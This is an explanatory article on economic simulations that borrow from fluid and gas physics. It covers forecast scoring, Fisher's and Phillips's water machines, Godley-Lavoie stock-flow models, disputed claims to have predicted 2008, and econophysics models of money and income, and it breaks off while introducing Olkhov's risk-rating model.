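# Economic simulations that borrow from the physics of flows, and how well they forecast

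## What a macroeconomic forecast is and what modellers take from physics

A macroeconomic forecast predicts quantities that describe a whole economy, such as output, inflation and unemployment. Central banks use these forecasts to set interest rates, and finance ministries use them to plan budgets. Most forecasters use aggregate models, whose variables are economy-wide totals and averages. A smaller group of economists and physicists instead simulates the households, firms and banks that make up an economy, or the flows of money and goods between them, and then adds up the totals. Many of their methods come from the physics of fluids and of large collections of particles.

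Even advocates of simulating an economy's parts do not yet claim that this gives better forecasts than modelling the totals. Farmer (2025), a physicist who turned to economics and has built several of these simulations, judged in his review *Quantitative agent-based models* that the newest ones forecast about as well as central banks' standard models. He called it "an open question" whether they can do better.

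### What a forecast predicts and how to score it

Forecasters care most about gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of a country's economy over a quarter or a year. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes comparable economic statistics, describes three ways to calculate it: add up the value that each industry adds, add up the incomes that people earn from production, or add up spending on finished goods and services and subtract imports. All three give the same number. Suppose a farmer sells wheat to a miller for 100, the miller sells flour to a baker for 160, and the baker sells bread to shoppers for 250. The farmer, miller and baker add 100, 60 and 90, which equals the 250 that shoppers spend. The totals agree because every payment is also somebody's receipt, a fact that the physics-minded modellers rely on heavily.

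GDP in current prices can rise just because prices rose. Inflation is the rate at which the average price level rises, and Callen (2008) explains in *What Is Gross Domestic Product?* that comparing two periods requires adjusting for it. If GDP in current prices grows by 5% while prices rise by 3%, real output has grown by a little under 2%. Forecasts of "growth" nearly always refer to real growth. A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends, so a forecast for the fourth quarter made from first-quarter data of the same year has a horizon of three quarters. Errors tend to grow with the horizon, so forecasters score each horizon separately.

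The usual score is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. For *n* forecasts *f* and the outcomes *y* that followed,

RMSE = √[ (1/*n*) · Σ (*y* − *f*)² ]

Take four quarters of invented growth figures, in per cent:

| Quarter | Forecast | Outcome | Error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

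The squared errors add up to 0.36, their average is 0.09, and the square root of that, the RMSE, is 0.3 percentage points. A lower RMSE is better, and this one is 25% smaller than a rival's RMSE of 0.4. The plain average size of the errors is only 0.25. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives big misses extra weight, and the fourth quarter alone contributes more than two thirds of the squared total. A single recession can therefore determine which of two models has the lower RMSE, and an RMSE from calm years is a poor guide to how a model will do in a slump.

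A good score means little if the modeller had already seen the test data. An out-of-sample forecast is one tested on data that played no part in building or fitting the model. *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a forecasting textbook, describes the common practice of keeping back about a fifth of the data for the test. In macroeconomics the forecaster usually goes back to some past quarter, fits the model to earlier data only, forecasts the following quarters, then moves forward one quarter and repeats the process. A chapter called *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* repeats a list of ways to cheat that the statistician Chris Chatfield drew up in 2000. They include fitting the model to the test data too, trying many models and reporting whichever did best on the test, and using the true future values of other variables. The last is legitimate if the modeller declares it, and the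 result is called a conditional forecast, such as a forecast of growth given the path that exports took. Its RMSE should not be compared directly with that of a forecast made without knowing future exports.

Statistical offices publish early estimates of GDP from incomplete returns and revise them for years. In *Forecasting*, a review of the field, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) warn that testing a model on revised figures can make it look better than it is, because no forecaster had those figures at the time. They also recommend comparing a model with several others, including naive ones such as the assumption that nothing will change, and testing statistically whether the difference in accuracy between two forecasters could be due to chance.

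### Forecasting from the totals

Three kinds of aggregate model serve as the usual rivals. The plainest is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1), which predicts a series from its own last value:

*y*ₜ = *c* + φ·*y*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here *y*ₜ is growth in quarter *t*, the forecaster estimates *c* and φ from past data, and εₜ is the unpredictable remainder, which averages zero and drops out of the forecast. With *c* = 0.2 and φ = 0.5, growth of 1.0% last quarter gives a forecast of 0.7% for the next, then 0.55%, then 0.475%, approaching a long-run average of 0.4%. Starting from an ordinary quarter, this equation can never forecast a recession, but it is still hard to beat because most quarters are ordinary.

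A vector autoregression, or VAR, does the same for several series at once. Growth next quarter depends on past growth, past inflation and past interest rates, and inflation and interest rates next quarter depend on the same list, each with different weights. Christopher Sims brought the method into macroeconomics in 1980. It needs a lot of data. Seven series with four past quarters of each need 29 coefficients per equation, 203 in all, and the quarterly record since the Second World War has only about 300 entries. Those entries are also similar to one another. Farmer reports that his student Samuel Wiese could compress the standard series into about 500 bytes, roughly eighty words of plain text. To deal with the shortage of data, forecasters use a Bayesian VAR, which starts from a cautious prior guess (often that each series stays where it is) and limits how far the data can move the coefficients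 from it.

The standard type of model at central banks is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which replaces statistical links with decisions. Households choose how much to spend based on the income they expect, firms set prices that they cannot change at every moment, and a central bank moves the interest rate by a rule. Xinhua's *What pay raises, ice cream prices reveal about 2026 Nobel Prize* (2026) gives the example of an ice-cream seller who sets prices for a whole season because new menus cost money, so when demand falls, output and jobs may adjust instead. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published the best-known DSGE model, for the United States, in 2007. They wrote these decisions as a system of linear equations, solved it for the path on which everyone's expectations are consistent with the model itself, and fitted the result to seven series: output growth, consumption,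 investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the short-term interest rate. In the model, random outside shocks push the economy off its path, and the agents' best responses bring it back.

A standard DSGE model starts from households and firms, but it is still an aggregate model because one typical household stands in for all of them. Economists developed these models to answer Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so statistical links between past totals may break just when a government relies on them. In October 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave the economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel to Robert Hall and Michael Woodford, whose work supplied much of the foundation for these models. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026), the Academy's announcement, notes that central banks and governments around the world now use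 them. The economist Lars Syll, however, called them "totally useless" in *‘Nobel Prize’ models* (2026).

Petropoulos and colleagues note that forecasts from VARs and DSGE models, like those from most regression equations, drift back towards a long-run average or equilibrium. If that equilibrium shifts, for instance after a financial crisis, the forecasts continue to return to the old one and miss in the same direction quarter after quarter.

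Farmer lists several advantages of simulating the parts of an economy. The first is that agents following simple rules need little computing, so the model still runs when it has a great many parts. A model with individual households and firms can also draw its parameters from censuses, tax records and company accounts, instead of estimating them all from those 500 bytes. He also argues that a simulation with imperfect decision-makers can generate booms and slumps without outside shocks, much as a pole balanced on a man's hand wobbles without wind because the man reacts late and overshoots. A DSGE model without shocks settles, under reasonable assumptions, to a fixed point, so its users have to explain the 2008 crisis by a shock that Farmer finds implausible. This is a good argument for trying simulations, but it doesn't show that their forecasts will be better, since a model can produce realistic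 booms and slumps at the wrong time.

### Three ways to describe a flow

Physicists have two standard descriptions of anything that flows, and traffic shows the difference well. An observer in a helicopter can follow every car, noting where each one is and how fast it is going. Or the observer can ignore the individual cars and record, at every milepost, how many there are per kilometre (the density, ρ) and their average speed (the velocity, *v*). Fluid dynamicists call the first description Lagrangian and the one based on mileposts Eulerian. If cars neither appear nor vanish on the road, density and velocity obey

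∂ρ/∂*t* + ∂(ρ*v*)/∂*x* = 0

The equation means that the number of cars on a stretch of road changes only by the difference between those that enter and those that leave. If a stretch holds 40 cars, and 30 enter and 25 leave over the next minute, it then holds 45. The equation is exact, but it cannot forecast a traffic jam without a rule for how drivers choose their speed.

Engineers often use a third, coarser picture, in which tanks are connected by pipes. It ignores what happens inside each tank and tracks only the tank levels and the flow rates in the pipes. Each level changes by inflow minus outflow.

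An agent-based model is the economic counterpart of following individual cars. It simulates many separate households, firms and banks, each with its own income, debts and rules of conduct. In *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, Axtell and Farmer give the example of a firm that cuts its price by 5% whenever unsold stock exceeds a target. At each step the agents gather information and act, and the computer works out who sold what to whom and who now owes money. The agents use those results in the next step. A laptop can simulate millions of agents because they follow rules instead of solving for the best possible decision, which becomes infeasible once a problem has a few dozen continuous variables.

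Fluid-type equations track density but not individuals. The "road" can also be a scale of wealth, where ρ is the number of households at each level and *v* is the speed at which households there grow richer or poorer. Such a model can show inequality widening, but it cannot show a chain of bankruptcies because it does not record which firm owes money to which bank.

In stock-flow accounts, each tank is a stock, an amount held at a moment, such as household deposits. A flow is an amount that moves per period, such as wages. If firms pay 100 in wages this month and households spend 90 of it, the household tank rises by 10 and the firms' tank falls by 10. These accounts are aggregate models too, but they must balance, which an ordinary VAR does not require. As with the traffic equation, the modeller still has to supply a rule, in this case one that determines why households spend 90 and not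 70.

### What carries over, and where the likeness fails

The modellers who work this way borrow five principles from physics, though few of them use all five:

- Conservation: every payment leaves one account and enters another, so that balance sheets always add up. Economists call this stock-flow consistency.
- Local interaction: agents deal with particular employers, shops and lenders, and no agent deals with "the economy".
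- Collective behaviour: growth and inflation come out of those dealings, as eddies in a stream come out of the motion of neighbouring bits of water.
- A measured starting state: the run begins from data on a real country at a real date, as a weather forecast begins from today's atmosphere.
- Repeated runs: the modeller runs the simulation many times with different random numbers, takes the average as the forecast and reads the uncertainty from the spread.

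Conservation needs more care in economics than in fluid flow, because money itself is not conserved. A bank that lends 1,000 creates a new deposit of 1,000 and a new debt of 1,000, and only the difference between the two stays at zero. A simulation also follows this rule only if its code enforces it. Farmer admits that his group's simulation of national economies turned out to break the rule, because it had no long-term bonds and so nobody paid for the government's borrowing.

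Economic simulations resemble simulations of physical flows least in their equations of motion. Engineers who simulate the same pipe start from the same equations for a viscous fluid. Axtell and Farmer observe that in fluid mechanics, astrophysics and atmospheric science, scientists understand the small-scale processes reasonably well and use computers to find their combined effect. Economists, by contrast, disagree about how a household decides what to save or how a firm decides whom to hire. Farmer concedes that the rules in agent-based models are to some degree ad hoc. Modellers can base these rules on surveys, laboratory experiments or records of past choices, or train learning algorithms to make the agents' choices, but different algorithms may produce different behaviour, and the modeller still has to pick one.

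Unlike water, people also react to forecasts. Petropoulos and colleagues describe forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves: a government that believes a prediction of recession may spend enough to prevent it, and firms that believe it may cut investment and bring it on. An engineer whose pipe simulation fails can rule out the laws of motion as the cause, but when a simulated economy differs from the real one, the fault may lie in the model's rules, the starting data, an outside event or the reaction to the forecast itself.

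## Water machines and money-flow accounts, from 1891

Two economists built physical models of an economy using water in tanks and pipes. Irving Fisher designed a floating apparatus in 1891 that calculated prices, and Bill Phillips finished a machine in 1949 that pumped water around a loop to represent the flow of national income. Both used their machines mainly for teaching. Later economists replaced the water with accounts and equations, and some of them argue that this approach predicted the 2008 crisis.

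### Fisher's floating cisterns

Fisher was a doctoral student at Yale, and the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs was one of his supervisors. Fisher wanted to know how a market settles on prices when every price depends on the others. If bread gets more expensive, people have less to spend on coats, and the price of coats changes too. In *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), he wrote equations for these links and designed a mechanism to solve them.

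Small cisterns float in a large tank, one for each pairing of a consumer and a good, so three consumers and three goods need nine. A wooden partition divides each cistern into a front and a back compartment. The water in the front represents the quantity that the person consumes in a year. The distance from the top of the cistern down to the water represents the good's marginal utility, or what one more unit is worth to that person. This distance is long in a nearly empty cistern because the first units of a good are worth the most. The front compartment is one inch thick and the back is as many inches thick as the price in dollars, so the water in the back represents price times quantity, the money spent.

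Tubes join all the front compartments for one good, such as bread, so its total supply stays the same and one person's extra loaf comes from somebody else. Other tubes join all the back compartments of one consumer, so the person's spending adds up to their income. Levers then keep everyone's marginal utilities in proportion to the prices. If a coat costs twenty times as much as a loaf, the last coat must be worth twenty times the last loaf to each person who buys both. The operator sets the supplies and incomes with stoppers, waits for the water to settle, and reads the prices from scales.

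In one experiment Fisher described, pressing a stopper raises a consumer's income and pushes water into that person's back compartments. The rear walls bulge outwards, and rods widen the back compartments of the same goods for everyone else, which represents a rise in price. Water then drains from the other consumers' front compartments into the richer person's. Most prices rise, but a good that the richer person hardly buys may become cheaper, which benefits a neighbour who lives mainly on that good. Fisher also used the apparatus to correct John Stuart Mill, who had apparently thought that doubling the supply of every good would halve every price.

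A colleague paid for a working model of Fisher's machine in 1893, and Fisher used it in his classes until it wore out and he replaced it in 1925. Brainard and Scarf (2000) simulated the design in *How to Compute Equilibrium Prices in 1891* and found that it does compute equilibrium prices, and can find more than one set where several exist.

Fisher's machine could not have forecast anything, though, because it did not represent time. The water showed where prices would settle, but not how long they would take or what would happen on the way. Money served only as a unit for measuring value, so nobody in the model held or owed any. Fisher acknowledged these limits. He wrote that panics belong to the "dynamics of economics", which nobody had yet treated systematically, and that an economist was as unfit to direct a Wall Street speculator as a physicist was to advise the captain of the tourist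 boat at Niagara.

### The Phillips machine

Phillips built a water machine that modelled how an economy changes over time. He had trained as an electrician at a New Zealand hydroelectric station and was studying at the London School of Economics (LSE) when lectures on interest rates confused him. According to de Vries (2024), in *The Phillips Machine and 3D Models in Economics*, he blamed a muddle between stocks and flows and noticed that the theory resembled a hydraulic system. Walter Newlyn, a friend who taught economics at Leeds, supplied the economics Phillips lacked and persuaded his department to advance £100. The two built the prototype in a Croydon garage in the summer of 1949, using air force surplus pumps and windscreen wipers from a Lancaster bomber, as Bissell (2007) recounts in *The Moniac*.

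Phillips started from one market. If producers add *u* units a week to the stock of a good and consumers take *v*, the stock *w* changes by the difference:

d*w*/d*t* = *u* − *v*

He then added three assumptions about behaviour, *u* = *lp*, *v* = *mp* and *w* = *np*, where *p* is the price and every variable is a departure from its normal level. Production rises with the price (*l* is positive), consumption falls (*m* is negative), and the price is high when stocks are low (*n* is negative). If consumers suddenly want Δ*v* more each week, the price follows

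*p* = Δ*v*/(*l* − *m*) · (1 − e^((*l* − *m*)*t*/*n*))

If *l* = 3, *m* = −2, *n* = −10 and Δ*v* = 5, the price rises towards 5/5 = 1 and covers about 63% of the distance in two weeks. At the new price, production is up by 3 and consumption by 5 − 2 = 3, so the stock stops falling, 10 units below where it started. The three assumptions alone determine the speed and size of the adjustment.

The full machine applied the same inflow-minus-outflow rule to a national economy. A pump lifted water representing national income to the top, and it fell down a central column. Pipes drew off taxes, savings and imports on the way down, and other pipes returned government spending, investment and exports.

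| Part of the machine | What it stood for | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom tank | Money that people need for everyday payments | National income flowed out in proportion to the level |
| Surplus balances tank | Money held beyond those needs | Savings flowed in and investment out; a higher level meant a lower interest rate |
| Foreign balances tank | Domestic currency held by foreigners | Imports flowed in and exports out; a higher level meant a weaker currency |
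| Spare tank | The central bank | The operator pumped money in or out |
| Tax valve | Taxation | It opened wider as national income rose |
| Consumption valve | Household spending | It followed after-tax income, with a delay, and the interest rate |

A float in a tank worked the valves through cords and pulleys. As the float moved, it raised or lowered a board with a slot cut in it, and a pin in the slot opened or closed the valve. The slot's shape represented the economic relationship, so changing its slope changed how strongly taxes responded to income. Doubling the depth of water behind a plain hole raises the flow by only about 41%, so Phillips cut a tapered opening that made the outflow proportional to the level.

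De Vries describes a run in which consumption is 2 billion, and investment and government spending are 1 billion each, so national income is 4 billion. The operator opens the investment valve to let through another 1 billion, while holding interest rates and the government's budget balance steady. Income rises by 2 billion, to 6 billion. The extra investment becomes income for people who spend half of it, their spending becomes income for others who also spend half, and so on, and 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. Each trip of the water took about half a minute and represented three or four months.

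Students learned quickly from the machine. James Meade, then a professor at the LSE, had one student set taxes and spending as Chancellor of the Exchequer and another set monetary policy as Governor of the Bank of England. He gave both the same target for national income and told each to ignore the other. Doron Swade, a curator at London's Science Museum, wrote in the computing-history bulletin Resurrection that the results were always disastrous. A second machine, a mirror image of the first, let a class simulate trade between two countries. Phillips and his partners made about fourteen machines, and the buyers included the Ford Motor Company and the central bank of Guatemala.

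Farber (2012) points out in *Historical Echoes* that Phillips's machine had no prices except the interest rate and the exchange rate, so it could not represent inflation. Phillips tried to fix this by drilling a hole in one of the tubes so that water squirted out whenever inflation occurred. Wiles (2012), in *Fluid Assets*, quotes a colleague who regularly came back to find the room flooded. Wiles also notes that Phillips had set the machine up for the British economy of 1949, and that modelling different conditions would have required a new device.

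Two writers for New Zealand's central bank, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, said the machine could make forecasts. But its readings were accurate only to about 4%. Real output in a rich country grows by around 2% in an ordinary year, so an error that large in national income could make a recession look like growth, or growth look like a recession. Phillips chose water although he knew that electronic machines might be more accurate. In his 1950 paper *Mechanical models in economic dynamics*, he said he was one of the economics students who found mathematical models hard to handle, and he wanted a model that people could understand by looking at it. Electronic computers took over the calculating during the 1950s. The water machines leaked, few people could repair them, and most ended up in basements.

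The Dutch central bank returned to hydraulics in the 1980s, using an on-screen animation to explain its large statistical model. De Vries describes the animation as a failure because coloured areas sometimes filled up without any tap being open. That could not happen in Phillips's machine, which used real water. Economists who work with equations need another way to ensure that every flow comes from somewhere.

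### From water to accounts

The American economist Morris Copeland asked in *A Study of Moneyflows in the United States* (1952) where the money comes from when a nation spends more, and where it goes when a nation spends less. He divided the economy into sectors, such as households, businesses, governments and banks, and recorded what each received, paid, lent and borrowed. Every transaction produces four entries. If a household pays a shop 100 by bank transfer, the household's spending rises by 100 and its deposit falls by 100, while the shop's sales and deposit each rise by 100. If the entries don't match, the accounts are missing a payment. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, took over Copeland's work and has published regular "flow of funds" accounts since the 1950s.

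These accounts record the past, but a forecast also needs rules for what people do next. Phillips took his rules from engineering, and in 1954 he treated the government as a controller, much like a thermostat. He advised it to respond to the size of a shortfall in output, how long it had lasted and how fast it was changing. A policy that ignored the rate of change could make the economy swing more.

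Jay Forrester, a computer pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the engineering further from the late 1950s in a method called system dynamics. He held that every system consists only of stocks and flows. His example, quoted on the web page *Forrester’s System Dynamics*, was a company's accounts, in which the balance sheet lists the stocks and the profit and loss statement lists the flows that change them. Ryder and Cavana (2021) rewrote Phillips's machine in system dynamics notation in *A System Dynamics Translation of the Phillips Machine*.

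Forrester's models consist largely of feedback and delay. Suppose a shop wants 100 units in stock, has 60, and each month orders half the shortfall on top of its usual sales. Deliveries take two months, and the manager doesn't count orders already on the way. Starting with the month of the first order, stock runs 60, 60, 80, 100, 110, 110, 105, 100, 97.5. The shop overshoots and then undershoots although its customers never changed their behaviour. Delays like this can make a model cycle without outside shocks, but someone still has to measure the delay and the size of the reaction. In 1971 Forrester published *World Dynamics*, which simulated population, resources and pollution far into the future. The economist William Nordhaus titled his 1973 review of the book "Measurement Without Data".

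### The simplest stock-flow consistent model

The economists Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie combined Copeland's accounts with rules of behaviour in *Monetary Economics* (2007). In their simplest example, the government pays for its purchases with money it issues, households hold whatever money they don't spend, and businesses produce what people order. Builders of agent-based models later adopted Godley and Lavoie's bookkeeping.

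The government spends *G* = 20 each period and takes 20% of income in tax. Households spend 0.6 of their disposable (after-tax) income and 0.4 of the wealth with which they started the period. With *Y* for income, *T* for tax, *C* for consumption and *H* for wealth at the end of the period, the model is

*Y* = *C* + *G*

*T* = 0.2 · *Y*

*C* = 0.6 · (*Y* − *T*) + 0.4 · *H*ₜ₋₁

*H* = *H*ₜ₋₁ + (*Y* − *T* − *C*)

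Households start with no wealth, so in the first period they spend 0.6 of their disposable income. Disposable income is 0.8 of income, so *C* = 0.48*Y*. Putting this into the first equation gives *Y* = 20 + 0.48*Y*, so *Y* = 38.46. Tax is 7.69, disposable income is 30.77 and consumption is 18.46. Households save the remaining 12.31. The government has spent 20 and collected 7.69, so its deficit is also 12.31. The two figures must match, because households can save only the money the government has paid out and not taxed back.

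In the second period households also spend 0.4 of that 12.31, or 4.92. Income is now (20 + 4.92)/0.52 = 47.93, and the rest follows in the same way.

| Period | Income | Tax | Disposable income | Consumption | Saving = deficit | Wealth at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.46 | 7.69 | 30.77 | 18.46 | 12.31 | 12.31 |
| 2 | 47.93 | 9.59 | 38.34 | 27.93 | 10.41 | 22.72 |
| 3 | 55.94 | 11.19 | 44.75 | 35.94 | 8.81 | 31.53 |
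| Settled | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Income closes about 15% of the remaining gap to 100 each period and reaches roughly 86 by the tenth. It stops rising at 100, where the 20% tax raises 20, equal to government spending. Disposable income is then 80, and households must spend all of it, since any saving would need a government deficit. Consumption is 0.6 of disposable income plus 0.4 of wealth (*H*), so 80 = 48 + 0.4*H* and wealth is 80. Wealth also equals the sum of all the government's past deficits.

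The accounts rule out many outcomes, such as households and the government both saving in this closed economy. The spending rule determines which of the remaining outcomes occurs. If households spend 0.7 of disposable income instead of 0.6, first-period income is 45.45, about 18% higher. Income still settles at 100, but wealth settles at 60. The accounts balance in both cases, but a forecaster who picks the wrong spending rate will get first-period income badly wrong.

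### Claims to have foreseen 2008

Godley applied this kind of accounting at the Levy Economics Institute, a research centre in New York State. It divides an economy into the private sector, the government and foreigners, whose surpluses and deficits must add up to zero. If the government runs a surplus of 1% of GDP and foreigners earn 3% of GDP more from the country than they spend there, the private sector must be spending 4% of GDP more than its income. The United States was in roughly this position in the late 1990s.

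In *Seven Unsustainable Processes* (1999), Godley argued that the long American boom depended on this private overspending. Official projections assumed continued growth and government surpluses, while the trade deficit showed no sign of closing. This was possible only if households and firms borrowed more every year and their debts kept growing faster than their incomes. Godley thought this could not last, and that when they stopped borrowing, spending would fall and the country would face a deep recession unless the government loosened its budget or exports rose.

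Godley was testing whether other people's forecasts were compatible with one another, and he did not say when the borrowing would stop. The next recession came in 2001 and was mild, partly because the government swung from surplus to deficit, as his argument required. But household debt kept growing until the housing market turned. Godley was right about the danger, but the financial crisis came nine years after his 1999 warning, so anyone who acted on it that year would have been very early.

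Dirk Bezemer, an economist at the University of Groningen, made the best-known version of the broader claim in 2009. He looked for people who had publicly warned of a recession that would follow from the property market, explained their reasoning, and attached some timing to it. He found twelve, including Godley, Steve Keen, Nouriel Roubini, Dean Baker and Robert Shiller. He thought they shared an interest in credit, debt and how finance differs from the production of goods, which standard models mostly left out. Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* reprints a summary in which Bezemer recommended "flow of funds" models for anticipating recessions that begin in finance.

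His list is a poor test of those models, because most people on it did not use one. Shiller was known for his work on house prices, and Peter Schiff was a stockbroker. Godley and Keen did have explicit models of money flows or debt, but two people are too few to show that the method works.

Bezemer also chose his forecasters after the crisis. Suppose 5,000 people comment publicly on the economy, and in any two-year period 1% of them warn of a slump caused by debt, whatever the economy is doing. Whenever a crisis comes, 50 of them will have a correct warning on record. Testing whether Bezemer's twelve did better than these commentators would require the forecasts of everyone who used similar reasoning, including those who warned of crises that never came.

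How well the Australian economist Keen forecast the crash depends on which warnings one counts. He published a mathematical model of debt-driven collapse in 1995 and warned in the media from December 2005. When the blogger Fabius Maximus questioned his record, Keen replied that academic papers take years to appear and so are the wrong place to look for a forecast. The blogger then reviewed the articles and interviews that Keen supplied, and judged that the early ones were too vague to count and the later ones came during or after the crash. Keen had said in December 2006 that Australia might already be in recession, and in February 2009 he warned of a debt-driven depression there, but Australia had neither. Still, readers of the *Real-World Economics Review* voted him the economist who had first and most clearly warned of the global collapse, with 1,152 votes.

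The blogger's standard is harsh because it requires a forecaster to foresee the bank failures as well as the recession. A debt model can reasonably identify a fragile economy without predicting the month of the crisis. Doctors do much the same for patients with high blood pressure. But this is a claim about risk, and testing it means counting the model's warnings, the crises that followed them, and the crises that came without a warning. The examples from 2008 are not enough for this test because they include only successes.

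Modellers have since built larger stock-flow models from national accounts. In 2016, Stephen Burgess and colleagues at the Bank of England and elsewhere built one of the United Kingdom and used it to work through scenarios. It included households, companies, banks, insurers and pension funds, the government and the rest of the world. The Levy Institute has continued Godley's 1999 approach, often starting from official growth projections and working out how much private borrowing they imply. This can show when a forecast depends on households borrowing at an implausible rate. However, these are conditional forecasts, and the modellers have published few out-of-sample comparisons with an AR(1) or a VAR, so there is little basis for saying that balanced accounts make a model's growth forecasts more accurate.

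## Equations that treat the economy as a fluid or a gas, from 2000

Godley and Lavoie's accounts combine all households into one group, so they can't show how many have nearly run out of money. An agent-based model can, but only by following each household separately. The density description used for traffic in the first section gives a level of detail between the two. Since 2000, several groups have applied it to economies, replacing position on the road with income, wealth or risk. Few of their models have produced forecasts that can be checked against data.

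### Replacing agents with a density

Physicists call the step from individuals to a density coarse-graining. Suppose a country has ten million households and a modeller sorts them by savings into bands 1,000 euros wide. Most bands hold thousands of households, so one family's bad month hardly changes the count, yet each band is narrow compared with the whole range of savings. When both conditions hold, the counts form a smooth curve *U*(*t*, *x*), the number of households per euro of savings near the level *x* at time *t*. The curve changes according to the continuity equation, which the first section applied to cars on a road:

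∂*U*/∂*t* + ∂(*vU*)/∂*x* = *Q*

- ∂*U*/∂*t* is the rate at which the density changes at one fixed level of savings.
- *vU* is the number of households that pass that level each month, where *v* is the speed at which households there are getting richer, in euros a month.
- ∂(*vU*)/∂*x* compares this traffic at neighbouring levels. It is positive when more households leave a band at the top than enter at the bottom, and the density then falls.
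- *Q* is the number of households that appear or vanish, for instance when young people leave home. For the cars it was zero.

For example, 500 households might have savings between 10,000 and 11,000 euros. At the lower edge of this band there are 0.6 households per euro, each saving 200 euros a month, so 120 enter in a month. At the upper edge there are 0.4 households per euro, each saving 150 euros a month, so 60 leave. If five new households also form with savings in this range, the band holds 565 households a month later.

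As in the traffic models, modellers still have to specify the behaviour, here *v* and *Q*, and they have done so in very different ways.

### Money as the energy of a gas

Drăgulescu and Yakovenko (2000), in *Statistical mechanics of money*, treated payments like collisions between molecules, in which one molecule gains exactly the energy that the other loses. They gave every simulated agent the same amount of money, then repeatedly picked two agents at random, chose one as the winner, and moved some money from the loser to the winner. If the loser couldn't pay, the trade didn't happen.

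At first the holdings spread out evenly on both sides of the average. Then agents began to pile up near zero, since nobody could go lower, and the distribution settled into an exponential curve:

*P*(*m*) = (1/*T*) · e^(−*m*/*T*)

Here *P*(*m*) is the density of agents holding an amount *m*, and *T* is the average holding, which corresponds to the temperature of a gas. The share of agents with more than *m* is e^(−*m*/*T*). If the average is 100, about 63% of agents hold less than the average and about 13.5% hold more than twice as much. Half hold less than 69, and the richest tenth own a third of the money. The agents are identical, so all of this inequality comes from luck.

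A case with three people and three coins shows why the curve slopes down. There are ten ways to share out the coins: one gives everybody one coin, six split them two, one and none, and three give one person everything. Random one-coin trades eventually make all ten equally likely. Any given person then has no coins in four of the ten, one coin in three, two in two and all three in one. With many people and many coins, this distribution becomes the exponential curve. The entropy of a distribution is the logarithm of the number of ways to produce it. In the simulations, entropy rose to its maximum at the exponential curve.

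Drăgulescu and Yakovenko got the same exponential curve whether the sum that changed hands was fixed or random, and also when agents took turns being a firm that borrowed, hired workers and sold goods. They then let agents borrow up to 800 in an economy where the average holding was 1,000. Debt counted as negative money, so the total stayed the same, but *T* rose to 1,800 and holdings became more unequal. *Statistical mechanics approach to the probability distribution of money* (2010) points out that the economist Martin Shubik had reached the exponential curve by a different route in 1999.

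The exponential curve appears only if each trade is as likely to run backwards as forwards. When the loser always paid a third of his money, the curve changed shape and hardly any agents were left with close to nothing. A tax on every trade, shared equally among all agents, also moved agents away from zero. Most real payments run one way, such as wages from firms to workers and rent from tenants to landlords, so there is no strong reason to assume in advance that a real economy would follow the exponential curve.

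### Incomes, wealth and a prediction about carbon

Data on how much money each person holds are hard to get, so physicists have mostly tested the curve on incomes. Ludwig and Yakovenko (2021), in *Physics-inspired analysis of the two-class income distribution*, used American tax returns from 1983 to 2018. They found that an exponential curve fits more than 90% of the population, and that the curves for different years nearly coincide once each year's incomes are divided by that year's *T*. In 2018, about 4% of people belonged to a separate upper group whose incomes follow a power law, in which the share of people earning more than *r* falls in proportion to 1/*r*^α. If α is 2, a quarter as many people earn more than a million dollars as earn more than half a million. On an exponential curve with a mean of $50,000, that fraction would be about 1/22,000.

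*Statistical Physics Perspective on Economic Inequality* (Yakovenko, 2023) reports that incomes in 67 countries follow an exponential distribution when the top and bottom of each country's distribution are left out. If all American incomes followed the exponential curve, the top 1% would receive 5.6% of the total and the bottom half 15%. In 2018 they actually received 21% and 12%. The top group's share has risen since 1983, with spikes during the dot-com and housing bubbles. The gas model does not explain this increase, which accounts for nearly all of the rise in inequality.

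The good fit for ordinary earners is weaker evidence for the gas model than it looks, because income, unlike energy in a gas, isn't conserved. Ludwig and Yakovenko therefore use another argument. If people's pay changes by similar dollar amounts at every level, with a slight downward drift, incomes settle into an exponential curve. If pay changes in proportion to income, as investment returns do, incomes follow a power law. This is a reasonable account of both ordinary and top earners, but it doesn't require agents that collide like gas molecules.

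The exponential curve fits wealth less well, and Drăgulescu and Yakovenko never expected it to fit. In March 2020, trillions of dollars of wealth disappeared and came back as share prices fell and recovered, even though many of the owners bought and sold nothing. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of American households own about two thirds of household wealth, twice the share the exponential curve predicts.

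This work has come closest to a tested forecast with carbon emissions. Yakovenko and two co-authors studied the Gini coefficient of emissions per person across countries. This measure of inequality is 0 when everyone is equal, close to 1 when one person has everything, and 0.5 for an exponential distribution. The coefficient had been falling since 1980, and in 2013 they predicted that it would soon stop falling at 0.5, because globalisation was mixing the world's economies as collisions mix a gas. It levelled off at about 0.5 in the figures for 2011 to 2017, and Yakovenko calls the prediction "spectacularly confirmed".

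They did name the level in advance, which few forecasters of inequality do. But this is one series over seven years, and it has a more ordinary explanation. China's emissions per person passed the world average in the 2000s, after which further Chinese growth no longer made countries more alike. Yakovenko also attributes global economic stagnation to maximum entropy, but world output grew by around 3% a year between 2013 and the pandemic. None of these papers forecasts a country's growth, inflation or unemployment.

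### Olkhov's fluid of risk ratings

Income is a poor scale for an economy that includes banks. Victor Olkhov, who worked at the Russian nuclear-fuel company TVEL and did this research independently, used risk instead. Rating agencies already grade large companies and banks from AAA downwards. *Econophysics Macroeconomic Model* (Olkhov, 2017) assumes that someone could grade every firm and household on a continuous scale. An agent's grade is its position, and the agent moves when its grade changes. Each kind of risk adds a dimension to the space.

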